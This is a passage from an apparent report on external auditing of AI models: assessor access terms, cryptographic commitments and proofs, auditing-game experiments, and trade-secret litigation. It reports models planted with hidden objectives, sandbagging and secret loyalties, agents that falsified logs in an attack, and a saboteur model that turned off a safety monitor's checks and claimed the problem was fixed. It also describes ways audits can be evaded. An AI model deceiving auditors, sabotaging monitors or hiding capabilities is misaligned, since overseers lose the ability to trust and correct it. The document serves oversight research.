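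| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| What the company can keep out | Some sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the assessor can still reveal | That redactions happened, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions limit its conclusions | Whether redactions affected its conclusions, and which access requests OpenAI refused |

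The rule on internal-only models could matter a great deal, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running a model that OpenAI never released. If Transluce found a tendency toward similar attacks in such a model during its pilot, it couldn't publish the result. It would report the result, unredacted, to the safety committee of the board that oversees OpenAI.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms. He welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

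NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

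Researchers at Nightingale think the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo can at least explain this publicly, so readers needn't mistake an inconclusive result for a finding of no problems.

Delayed publication is another common restriction. OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Security researchers often accept similar delays, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers.

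Brundage and colleagues recommend that the most advanced developers soon move to the second of their four assurance levels, at which auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI partly meet that standard, but they are voluntary, and each company still controls most of the evidence.

### Checking that the disclosed model is the one in use

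An assessor may examine a model thoroughly and still not know whether customers get the same one. X's published code had this problem, and confidential access doesn't solve it. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected an emissions test and ran more cleanly until it ended. An AI company could similarly send an auditor's queries to a better-behaved model than the one its customers use.

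A dishonest developer could also use the right model but return its answer to a different question. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers and found that seeing the models' internal layers determined whether they could catch it.

Cryptography offers more general protection. In 2017, Kroll and colleagues proposed two tools for automated decisions: commitments, which fix a rule in advance without revealing it, and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a particular decision followed the rule.

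The toy lender could commit to its model as follows:

1. It puts the weights, the threshold and the scoring code in one file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint. With the common function SHA-256, the fingerprint has 64 characters, and changing a single digit of the file produces a completely different one.
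3. It sends the fingerprint to the regulator before using the model.
4. If there is a dispute, it gives the file to an inspector, who recomputes the fingerprint and compares the two.

Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, so the lender can't later produce a fairer formula and claim it was the original. The random number prevents rivals from guessing the weights. If each weight lies between −1 and 1 and has two decimal places, there are only about 8 million possible combinations, and a rival who knew the rest of the file could otherwise try them all in seconds.

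Committing to a model takes little computing time, even when the model is large. An ordinary computer can compute the fingerprint of a small chat model's 14-gigabyte file in about a minute or less. But the fingerprint only proves that the file existed when the lender sent the fingerprint, so the lender could commit to a fair formula and use another one.

An inspector with the file can check this by rerunning past decisions from the lender's records. This works well for the toy model, but with a chat model the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, because rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. These differences occasionally change a word, and then the rest of the answer. The inspector therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a developer might be able to cheat without exceeding that tolerance.

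### Proving that a committed model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check a decision without seeing the model. Suppose that the refused neighbour wants to know whether the lender really applied its committed formula to her, but the lender won't reveal the weights. Multiplying everything by 100 to avoid decimals, her score is:

4 × 40 − 6 × 10 − 80 × 1 = 20

The threshold is 50, so the lender refused her. To prove it, the lender's software does the following:

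1. It commits to the weights 4, −6 and −80, using a type of commitment that allows proofs about the hidden numbers.
2. It breaks the calculation into simple equations: 4 × 40 = 160, 6 × 10 = 60, 80 × 1 = 80, and 160 − 60 − 80 = 20. Further equations show that 20 is below 50.
3. It encodes all these numbers in polynomials, formulas built from powers of a variable. It constructs them so that two polynomials are identical only if every equation is true.
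4. The neighbour's software picks a random point, and the lender shows that the two polynomials have the same value there. In practice, a hash function usually picks the point, so that the two sides needn't exchange messages.
5. Random numbers mixed into the polynomials keep the revealed values from giving away the weights.

Checking one random point is enough because different polynomials rarely agree. Two different polynomials of degree one million, which a large calculation might produce, can have the same value at no more than a million points. With about 10³⁸ points to choose from, the chance of picking a point where they agree is at most about 1 in 10³².

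The neighbour now knows that the lender used the committed formula on an income of 40,000 euros, a debt of 10,000 and a flagged postcode. If every applicant gets a proof against the same commitment, the applicants know that the lender used the same rule for all of them. The proof doesn't establish that the rule is fair, because it works just as well with the postcode penalty in the formula.

The proof also doesn't show that the inputs are right. The lender could prove that it had correctly calculated a score from the wrong debt figure at the branch whose form recorded debt in single euros. The applicant would notice the mistake only if the proof came with the inputs. A developer could also commit to a misaligned chat model and prove that every harmful answer came from it. Cryptography can establish which model is in use and that everyone gets the same one, but someone still has to assess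 whether the model is good.

The developer can also use the technique to prove a measurement, for example that a committed model got 95% of a committed test set right. This would stop it from inventing results or from testing a special version as Meta did with Llama 4, though the test itself could still be a poor one.

These proofs are slow to generate for large models. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved one pass of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights over about 2,000 tokens of text. Generating the proof took just under 15 minutes on a graphics chip that could do the original calculation in about a second. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes, and anyone could check it within seconds. In 2025, *zkGPT* proved an output of GPT-2, a 2019 model with little more than 100 million weights, in under 25 seconds. The same year, *zkPyTorch* reported about 150 seconds per token for a Llama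 model with 8 billion weights on a single processor core. At that rate, proving a 500-token answer would take about 21 hours.

Newer systems may be faster, since the computation required has been falling quickly. But today's leading models are much larger than these, and proving every answer from a popular chat service would require an enormous improvement.

A regulator could need far fewer proofs if it chose which answers to check at random, after the developer has given them. If a developer secretly uses another model for 5% of its answers and the regulator demands proofs for 100 randomly chosen answers, the chance that all 100 came from the right model is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

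### Proving which data trained a model

A developer might also want to prove that it trained a model on the data it described. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes one approach, in which a verifier repeats parts of the training. The developer hands over the data in the order the model saw it, the training code, and copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier reruns some stretches of the training, starting each from a saved copy, and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy.

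The verifier can also test for memorization. Models tend to predict text better just after training on it, so if a saved copy predicts the data it was supposedly just trained on no better than unseen data, the record is probably false. This test takes much less computation than repeating the whole run, but the verifier sees everything. The test could also miss small additions, such as the 250 poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues, because each one may change the model less than the rounding differences that the verifier has to accept.

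A zero-knowledge version keeps both the data and the weights hidden but requires much more computation. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested one on an image classifier with 10 million weights. Proving each training step on a batch of 16 images took about 15 minutes. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take over three months, and a small chat model is 700 times larger. Checking the final proof takes a fraction of a second, however long the training was.

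Such a proof could show that a disputed book wasn't in the committed dataset, or that nobody had added poisoned documents after the developer committed to it. But it wouldn't show which traits the model had acquired from the data. A developer could prove that a student model was trained only on lists of numbers, and the student could still have acquired its teacher model's preference for owls.

### Inspections, logs and secure chips

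On-site inspectors can do much of this without advanced cryptography. They can compute the fingerprint of the file a server is running and compare it with the commitment. They can also send test questions as ordinary customers, so the company can't single them out for different treatment. The model's size hardly matters for either check. But the inspectors see only the servers they visit, and only on the day of the visit.

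Logs cover the time between visits if nobody can rewrite them. A company can add to each log entry a fingerprint of the previous one and send the latest fingerprint to the regulator every day. Changing an old entry would change every fingerprint after it, and the latest one would no longer match the regulator's copy. This method wouldn't catch an entry that was false from the start. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified the record of a command as they ran it, so such a log would have preserved the false version.

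Some newer chips can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This adds little to the cost of running even large models, so it is currently far more practical for a chat service than a zero-knowledge proof. However, it only works if the machine's owner can't extract the key. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail that can forge such statements from recent Intel and AMD processors, and undermine those from Nvidia's AI chips, with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which an AI company has whenever it runs its own data centre.

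## Experiments on which access reveals misalignment

An outside assessor may get anything from a chat window to a company laptop. Developers resist giving more access because it could expose trade secrets. Whether to push for it depends on how much more an assessor finds with it. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Researchers have since tested this by planting faults in models and counting how often auditors with different access find them, with mixed results.

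### What more access allows

The argument rests largely on a list of techniques. An auditor who can only query a model has to guess which inputs will make it fail and try them. With the weights, she can calculate which small change to an input would push the output furthest towards failure, make that change and repeat. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the best attacks on closed models came from running this kind of search on an open model and then trying the result on the closed one. Training data and documentation help an auditor decide where to look for failures.

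One query can prove that a model has a particular fault, but without further assumptions no finite number of queries can prove that the fault is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chat model panders to its users' politics. Even after a thousand even-handed answers, the model might pander to the next user. It would be stronger evidence against pandering if nobody could tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, because the model can't tailor its answers to a difference that its activations don't reflect. In a large model, though, this test would probably be inconclusive, because the activations are likely to reflect the user's politics whether or not the model panders.

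More access lets auditors use more techniques, but an auditor with a deadline might still find nothing extra, or waste the week on a tool that doesn't work.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known test is an auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They planted the fault in three steps:

1. They trained a model on invented documents about the reward models that grade chat models' answers during training. According to the documents, these graders have odd biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate.
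2. They trained the model to exploit many of these biases. It then also exploited others that it had read about but had never been rewarded for, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing the graders.
3. They trained it not to admit this.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data uncovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only send queries, did not.

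Nobody would connect chocolate in a recipe with an aim, and the model wouldn't explain it. The other teams could search the training data, where the invented documents described the biases in plain English. They could also use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features a person can label, to get ideas about what to search for.

The winners all had both the weights and the data, so the game can't show which mattered more. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, offers a partial answer. It replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can replay the game many times without remembering the solution. A single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Two tools were key to winning: interpretability tools, which need the model's internals, and a search of the training data by meaning.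 In one run, an internal feature suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by chatting with the model. Anthropic also used the game to develop the agents, so the win rates may overstate their ability.

Access to the training data therefore explains a good part of the human teams' success, but it probably helped more than it would in a real case, because those documents came close to stating the answer. A developer whose model picked up a bad aim by accident would have no such documents. In the emergent misalignment experiments, for example, the data contained only insecure code.

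The fourth team's failure is also weaker evidence about the limits of queries than it seems. In a follow-up study, Marks and colleagues got the model to reveal what it had learned about the biases by having it write the user's side of a conversation. Its training not to reveal this had covered the assistant's side.

### Fifty-six models

One model and four teams are too few to support much generalisation. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model, for example, subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour through either documents that described it or sample conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced four versions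 of each behaviour.

The auditor was an AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (plain chat) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
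| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, and each uses a second language model as a helper that writes many varied prompts and returns all the answers at once. Without the helper, the same techniques were no better than plain chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

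Five tools that read or alter a model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker concealment training. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. With the stronger concealment training, the agent's success rate was 3 to 4 percentage points lower with these tools than with plain chat.

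The auditing agent did worse with more information, partly because it kept following false leads. When it pushed a model's activations towards honesty, the model often reported faults it didn't have. In other runs, the agent had good evidence but didn't see what it meant. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

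*AuditBench* therefore measures what a particular auditor can do with a tool, which may be much less than the tool makes possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when it came out in 2025, and a stronger auditor might learn more from the activations.

How the researchers had trained a model affected the agent's success at least as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. The average was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the easiest group. A model trained on documents about itself may well produce another one when asked to continue a text, which would explain the result. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat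 by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### A generous kind of black box

The best tools in *AuditBench* also need control over the full text the model reads, which a customer of a commercial service may not get. A chat model reads one long text in which special markers show whose turn it is, and the provider's software normally inserts these markers. To have the model write the user's turn, the auditor must place the marker for a user's message and let the model continue. For text completion, the auditor must leave the markers out, and to start the model's answer for it, the auditor must write inside the assistant's turn.

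None of this requires the weights, so it counts as black-box access under Casper and colleagues' definition. But a provider could also give an auditor "black-box access" through an interface that accepts only finished user messages, which would rule out the three tools that worked best. A contract or statute that promises API access should specify whether it includes control over the raw text.

### Faults that show in the outputs

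Queries do much better when the model is small and the fault is an ordinary performance error. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small networks on simulated patients to predict death after a brain haemorrhage. They falsified one network's training labels to under-record deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. When the auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could run calculations, it found the affected group in all six runs. In separate tests on networks of up to 38,401 weights, it recovered planted relationships between inputs and risk in all 39 runs. Querying the networks worked as well as having access to their weights.

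The weights were much less useful to an auditor that could not run calculations. GPT-6 Astra could read the planted relationships from the raw numbers of a network with 353 weights, but became unreliable at 3,457. An auditor was therefore better off with a calculator but no weights than with the weights alone.

Liu and Yang then used real data in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026). They trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an implausible jump in risk, for example at a certain age. Using only queries, GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. For two networks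 without planted flaws, access to the weights as well barely improved its description of them.

It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but tiny, while 15% of all 1,089 described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. A regulator who received such a list would have to check every item, though she could also do that with queries. A script written by people who knew which three kinds of flaw to expect found all 24 flaws, and none of its reports failed the test.

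These models have only 25 inputs, most of them yes-or-no questions, so an auditor can vary one at a time, as with the toy loan model. A chat model has no short, fixed set of inputs to vary in this way.

### Varying access, queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured how far one resource can replace another. For each of three tasks, they trained small neural networks to act as the auditor and varied how many of the audited model's layers the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was.

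In one task the auditor had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between two groups' average predictions. Once the auditor was reasonably large, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while seeing inside the model cut it by only 1 to 3. This is expected because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs more of them. If a lender approves 70% of one group and 50% of another, a sample of 50 applicants from each group estimates the 20-point gap with a standard error of about 10 points. With 5,000 from each, the standard error falls to about 1 point.

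Access mattered much more for catching a developer who answers a query with the model's output for a different input. The researchers picked substitute inputs that flipped the decision but left the model's confidence about the same. The toy lender could cheat this way by running the refused neighbour's application with an unflagged postcode whenever an inspector asked about it. An auditor who saw only the decision had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing, however many queries it made. On average, seeing the raw score added 0.08 to the AUC, the last internal layer another 0.06 and the first layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and so still carries traces of which application the model actually processed.

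A more determined developer could also fake the layers, though inventing a consistent set is harder than flipping one answer. An auditor with her own copy of the weights wouldn't need a detector, since she could run the query herself and compare the results.

The last task was to detect lies in replies from four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Access to the layer nearest the output raised the AUC by 0.13, and each layer further from the output added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 100 labelled transcripts and access to that one layer did slightly better than an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to any layer (0.92 against 0.90).

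Those figures apply to the kind of lie the auditor had trained the detector on, in which the model was instructed to deceive. On other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knew something, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and in some cases the detector did no better than guessing. More transcripts often made this worse. The detector may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction rather than of lying. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to catch misalignment by reading activations, because a misaligned model won't have been told to lie in a system prompt.

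### Models that hide their abilities, and models that hide nothing

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game with FAR.AI and Anthropic. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests that a developer might use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. A second team had to identify which models were underperforming on purpose. Using queries and activations, it classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three honest models.

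When the auditors were then allowed to train the models, their score rose to two out of five, which is still worse than tossing a coin. More usefully, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the underperforming models' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, which is why the auditors couldn't tell the two groups apart. A regulator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to make that distinction and can test each model again after the extra training.

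In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty to a particular politician in a model. Queries almost never exposed the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about, but a scan of the training data flagged some of the planted examples.

Misaligned models that don't try to hide are easier to catch. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to conceal it. Asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one of them turned off all of the monitor's checks and reported the problem fixed. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each of five models, the three saboteurs and two harmless ones. A researcher then had two hours to examine the results and correctly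 identified the saboteurs.

The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations correctly, but averaging hid them. If a model commits sabotage in 1% of 2,100 conversations, the 21 incriminating transcripts barely change the average. The researcher won by reading the conversations with the worst scores, so an auditor who received only the developer's summary statistics would have missed two of the saboteurs.

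### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because of what each left out. *AuditBench* tested queries and activations, but it didn't give its agent the training data or let it retrain the models, the kinds of access that helped most in the hidden-objective and sandbagging games. Its finding that black-box tools beat white-box tools is about the interpretability tools of 2026, while Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access also covers data and fine-tuning.

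A success rate of 58% also does not show that queries are enough, because the agent failed in 42% of runs even with its best tool and ten guesses per model. On the hardest group it mostly failed whichever tool it used, so neither black-box nor white-box access was sufficient there.

The kind of fault explains much of the remaining difference in results. If a fault shows up in ordinary outputs, as a fairness gap does, more queries will find it and more access adds little. If it shows up only in rare situations, the auditor has to guess the situation, and training data or a readable feature can narrow the search. If the developer or the model is faking answers, the outputs may contain no evidence of the fault. The hidden-objective game falls between these cases because auditors could see the symptoms but not their cause.

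Access requirements should therefore vary with the audit. A city checking a hiring tool for bias would do better to ask for more data than for the weights. For a frontier model, it seems safest to ask for raw prompt control, searchable training data and permission to fine-tune before asking for interpretability tools, though this ranking rests on a handful of experiments. Developers can allow fine-tuning without handing over the weights, and some already sell it as a service.

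METR relied on written reasoning in the Hugging Face investigation, but this source is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

### Planted faults and natural ones

The main objection to nearly all of these experiments is that researchers planted the faults themselves, so auditors may have been looking for something unlike real misalignment.

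Planted faults could well be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Researchers usually install them with a short burst of extra training on one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the activations of 33 models altered this way with those of the original models. The differences revealed the subject of the extra training, even when the models were processing unrelated text. An aim that emerged gradually over months of ordinary training might leave no such trace, and there would be no clean original to compare with. If so, experiments with planted faults would make white-box tools look better than they are in practice.

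Experiments can also make misalignment look harder to detect than it sometimes is. In the sandbagging game, one team built its models specifically to fool the other. This imitates a malicious developer fairly well, but a model that learned to underperform by accident might do so clumsily, or reveal it in its written reasoning.

Researchers usually defend planting faults in models by saying that they can't count how often auditors miss a fault unless they already know what it is, and nobody knows this for natural faults. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to limit the risk that planted faults differ from natural ones by planting the same behaviours in several ways. But the auditors' success rate ranged from 22% to 51% across the resulting groups of models, and nobody knows which group a future misaligned model would resemble.

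A better test of an auditing method uses faults that nobody planted. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method that requires the auditor to be able to train the model. The auditor fine-tunes the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but lets only a small fraction of the trainable weights change. Slight changes are enough to make a model that already has the behaviour somewhere show it everywhere, but a model without the behaviour can't learn it from scratch with so few weights.

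The first experiment used five pairs of models, with a different behaviour planted in one model of each pair. Ten kinds of prompting attack couldn't distinguish the two models, but fine-tuning with 5% of the weights distinguished them in all five pairs.

Kane and colleagues then tested Qwen3.6, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Nobody trained it to do this, and it showed no sign of it on their test prompts. When fine-tuning could change only 5% of the trainable weights, the model faked running code at 64% of the level it reached when all of them could change. For two control behaviours, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. The auditor must suspect the behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it. The researchers haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

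Even testing on known natural faults gives only a partial answer. The researchers knew that Qwen3.6 fakes running code because an earlier team had found prompts that made it do so, after a very large automated search. Somebody has already found every known fault, often with queries, so tests on them can't show how many faults nobody has found with any kind of access.

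## Legal limits on disclosure and its costs

A searchable copy of the training data and permission to retrain the model were among the most useful kinds of access in those experiments. Developers will usually object to providing either, and their lawyers can invoke trade secrecy, free speech, the constitutional protection of property and, for source code, trade agreements. Disclosure can also do harm by helping people cheat or by exposing personal records. Most of these objections are much stronger against publication than against showing the same material to one inspector.

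### What counts as a trade secret

American law doesn't require anyone to register a trade secret. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must be valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out. California's definition is similar. An owner who goes to court must also describe the secret precisely enough to distinguish it from what is generally known in the field.

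The learning algorithm usually fails this test because it is already public. Logistic regression, for example, is in textbooks. The weights of an unpublished model pass easily. A dataset can pass even if every page in it is on the public web, because its value may lie in how the pages were selected. Bad test results fit less clearly, since they are commercially sensitive mainly because customers might read them.

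Trade secret law protects against theft and breach of confidence, but it doesn't stop someone from working out the secret. A tester who recovered the toy lender's rule from a few test applications would have acted lawfully unless she had agreed to terms that prohibited it. Trade secrecy also doesn't give a company a general right to withhold material from a court. Judges more often restrict who sees the material than excuse the company from disclosing it.

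### A prison sentence and a teaching job

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis on suspicion of driving the car in a shooting. He denied taking part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, officials scored him with COMPAS, the risk assessment tool that ProPublica later analysed in Florida, and it rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

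In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of his COMPAS score because the developer, Northpointe, kept the weighting of the factors secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him because he could check his questionnaire answers and the public records behind the score, and because the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS if the score doesn't determine the sentence and comes with written warnings. Judges must be warned, for example, that the method is proprietary and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders as riskier than they are.

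Checking the answers would reveal a wrong entry, such as another person's conviction, but not whether the formula was accurate or fair. A judge who reads the warnings knows to be careful, but can't tell how much to discount the score without seeing the weights.

Houston's school district used EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS, to estimate how much each teacher raised pupils' test scores, and wanted to dismiss teachers who rated poorly. When the teachers' union sued, its expert got limited access to the program and couldn't reproduce the teachers' scores. The district also said it couldn't promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because rerunning the analysis might change everyone else's.

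In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, let the teachers' due-process claim go to trial. Public employees with a protected interest in their jobs are entitled to a fair procedure before losing them, and these teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. Smith accepted that SAS could keep its secrets, but if the secrecy made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to bar the district from using the scores to dismiss people. The district settled that October, before trial, and agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

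The two rulings are formally compatible, since COMPAS was only one consideration in Loomis's sentence, whereas a low EVAAS score could lead to a teacher losing her job. It is still odd that a teacher got more protection from a secret formula than a man facing prison did. Smith's remedy seems the better one for secret software in government, because it leaves the company's property intact and makes the agency either give up the secrecy or stop using the software to make the decision. France's Constitutional Council took much the same position on fully automated decisions.

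### Protective orders and closed review

Under a protective order, an expert typically signs a confidentiality agreement, reads the code on a computer without an internet connection, and files any report under seal. The terms can make the inspection nearly useless. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey murder case, the developer of the DNA program TrueAllele offered to let the defence's expert read the code under supervision, taking only handwritten notes. The program has about 170,000 lines, and the developer estimated that reading them at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. In 2021 an appeals court instead ordered access to the code under a protective order, so that the defence could test the program properly.

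A protective order also keeps the findings from other people who need them. While the order on New York's Forensic Statistical Tool was in force, defendants in the laboratory's other cases had little chance to use what Nathaniel Adams had found.

A judge or regulator can also examine the material without showing it to the other side, as the EU Court of Justice allowed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. This protects the secret best, but few judges could find an undocumented function in 170,000 lines of code, and the person affected can't point out what the judge has missed.

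### xAI's case against California

AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries, requires publication, so a protective order can't help a developer that objects. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and published a brief summary the next day. In its complaint, xAI calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI claims that the law takes its property without compensation, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

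On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued (PPC Land, 2026). He first rejected the state's argument that xAI had no standing to sue, because xAI had published only part of what the law might require and California wouldn't promise not to take action against it.

xAI's property claim rests on the Fifth Amendment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property and that forced disclosure can amount to taking it. Whether it does depends largely on whether the owner could reasonably have expected confidentiality when it developed the information. AB 2013 also covers models released before its enactment, which could strengthen the claim, according to *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic had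 already posted summaries without apparent difficulty, so xAI would probably have to show that its own summary would reveal more than theirs did.

Bernal didn't have to decide what a fair expectation was, because xAI hadn't identified a secret. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes him as accepting that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. In its complaint, xAI said that differences between developers' datasets matter commercially, but not that its own datasets were unusual in size or content, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Because a court can accept the details under seal, a company can prove a secret without making it public, although companies sometimes complain that they can't.

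The speech claim was closer, and its outcome depends on how strictly a court reviews the law. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wanted, the state needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny, which applies to most regulation of commercial speech, requires that the law directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. It applies to purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures, which must be reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

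Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny, treating the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide which AI model to use. xAI had argued that no consumer could usefully evaluate a model from facts about its training data, which Bernal thought strained credulity. The argument is more plausible for a summary like OpenAI's, which describes "trillions of tokens" from unnamed sources. Bernal also found too little evidence to say whether the law goes further than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its speech claim, which falls short of the likelihood required for an injunction.

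On vagueness, xAI complained that the law doesn't define "dataset". Bernal noted that xAI used the word throughout its own complaint without trouble.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argued there that even a partial list of sources could tip off rivals about what data to collect, as Popular AI reports. California replied that the law asks only for high-level descriptions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting the state, compared the summary to an ingredient label and stressed that developers needn't hand over datasets, algorithms or source code. It asked the court to apply *Zauderer*. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also argues for a relaxed standard.

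California is defending the law partly by interpreting it to require less information in each summary, which weakens xAI's claims but also means outsiders learn less. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused his part of the case until the appeal ends. A ruling for xAI would only suspend enforcement temporarily, but Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, thinks the case could set a precedent that invalidates or weakens transparency laws across the country.

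### Facts, opinions and forecasts

The Ninth Circuit has decided several disputes over forced disclosure. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), it considered AB 587, a California law that required large social media platforms to report twice a year whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference, and how many posts they had acted on in each. The trial judge had upheld the requirement under *Zauderer* because the reports merely described existing policies. The appeals court instead held that the reports weren't commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement probably failed that test.

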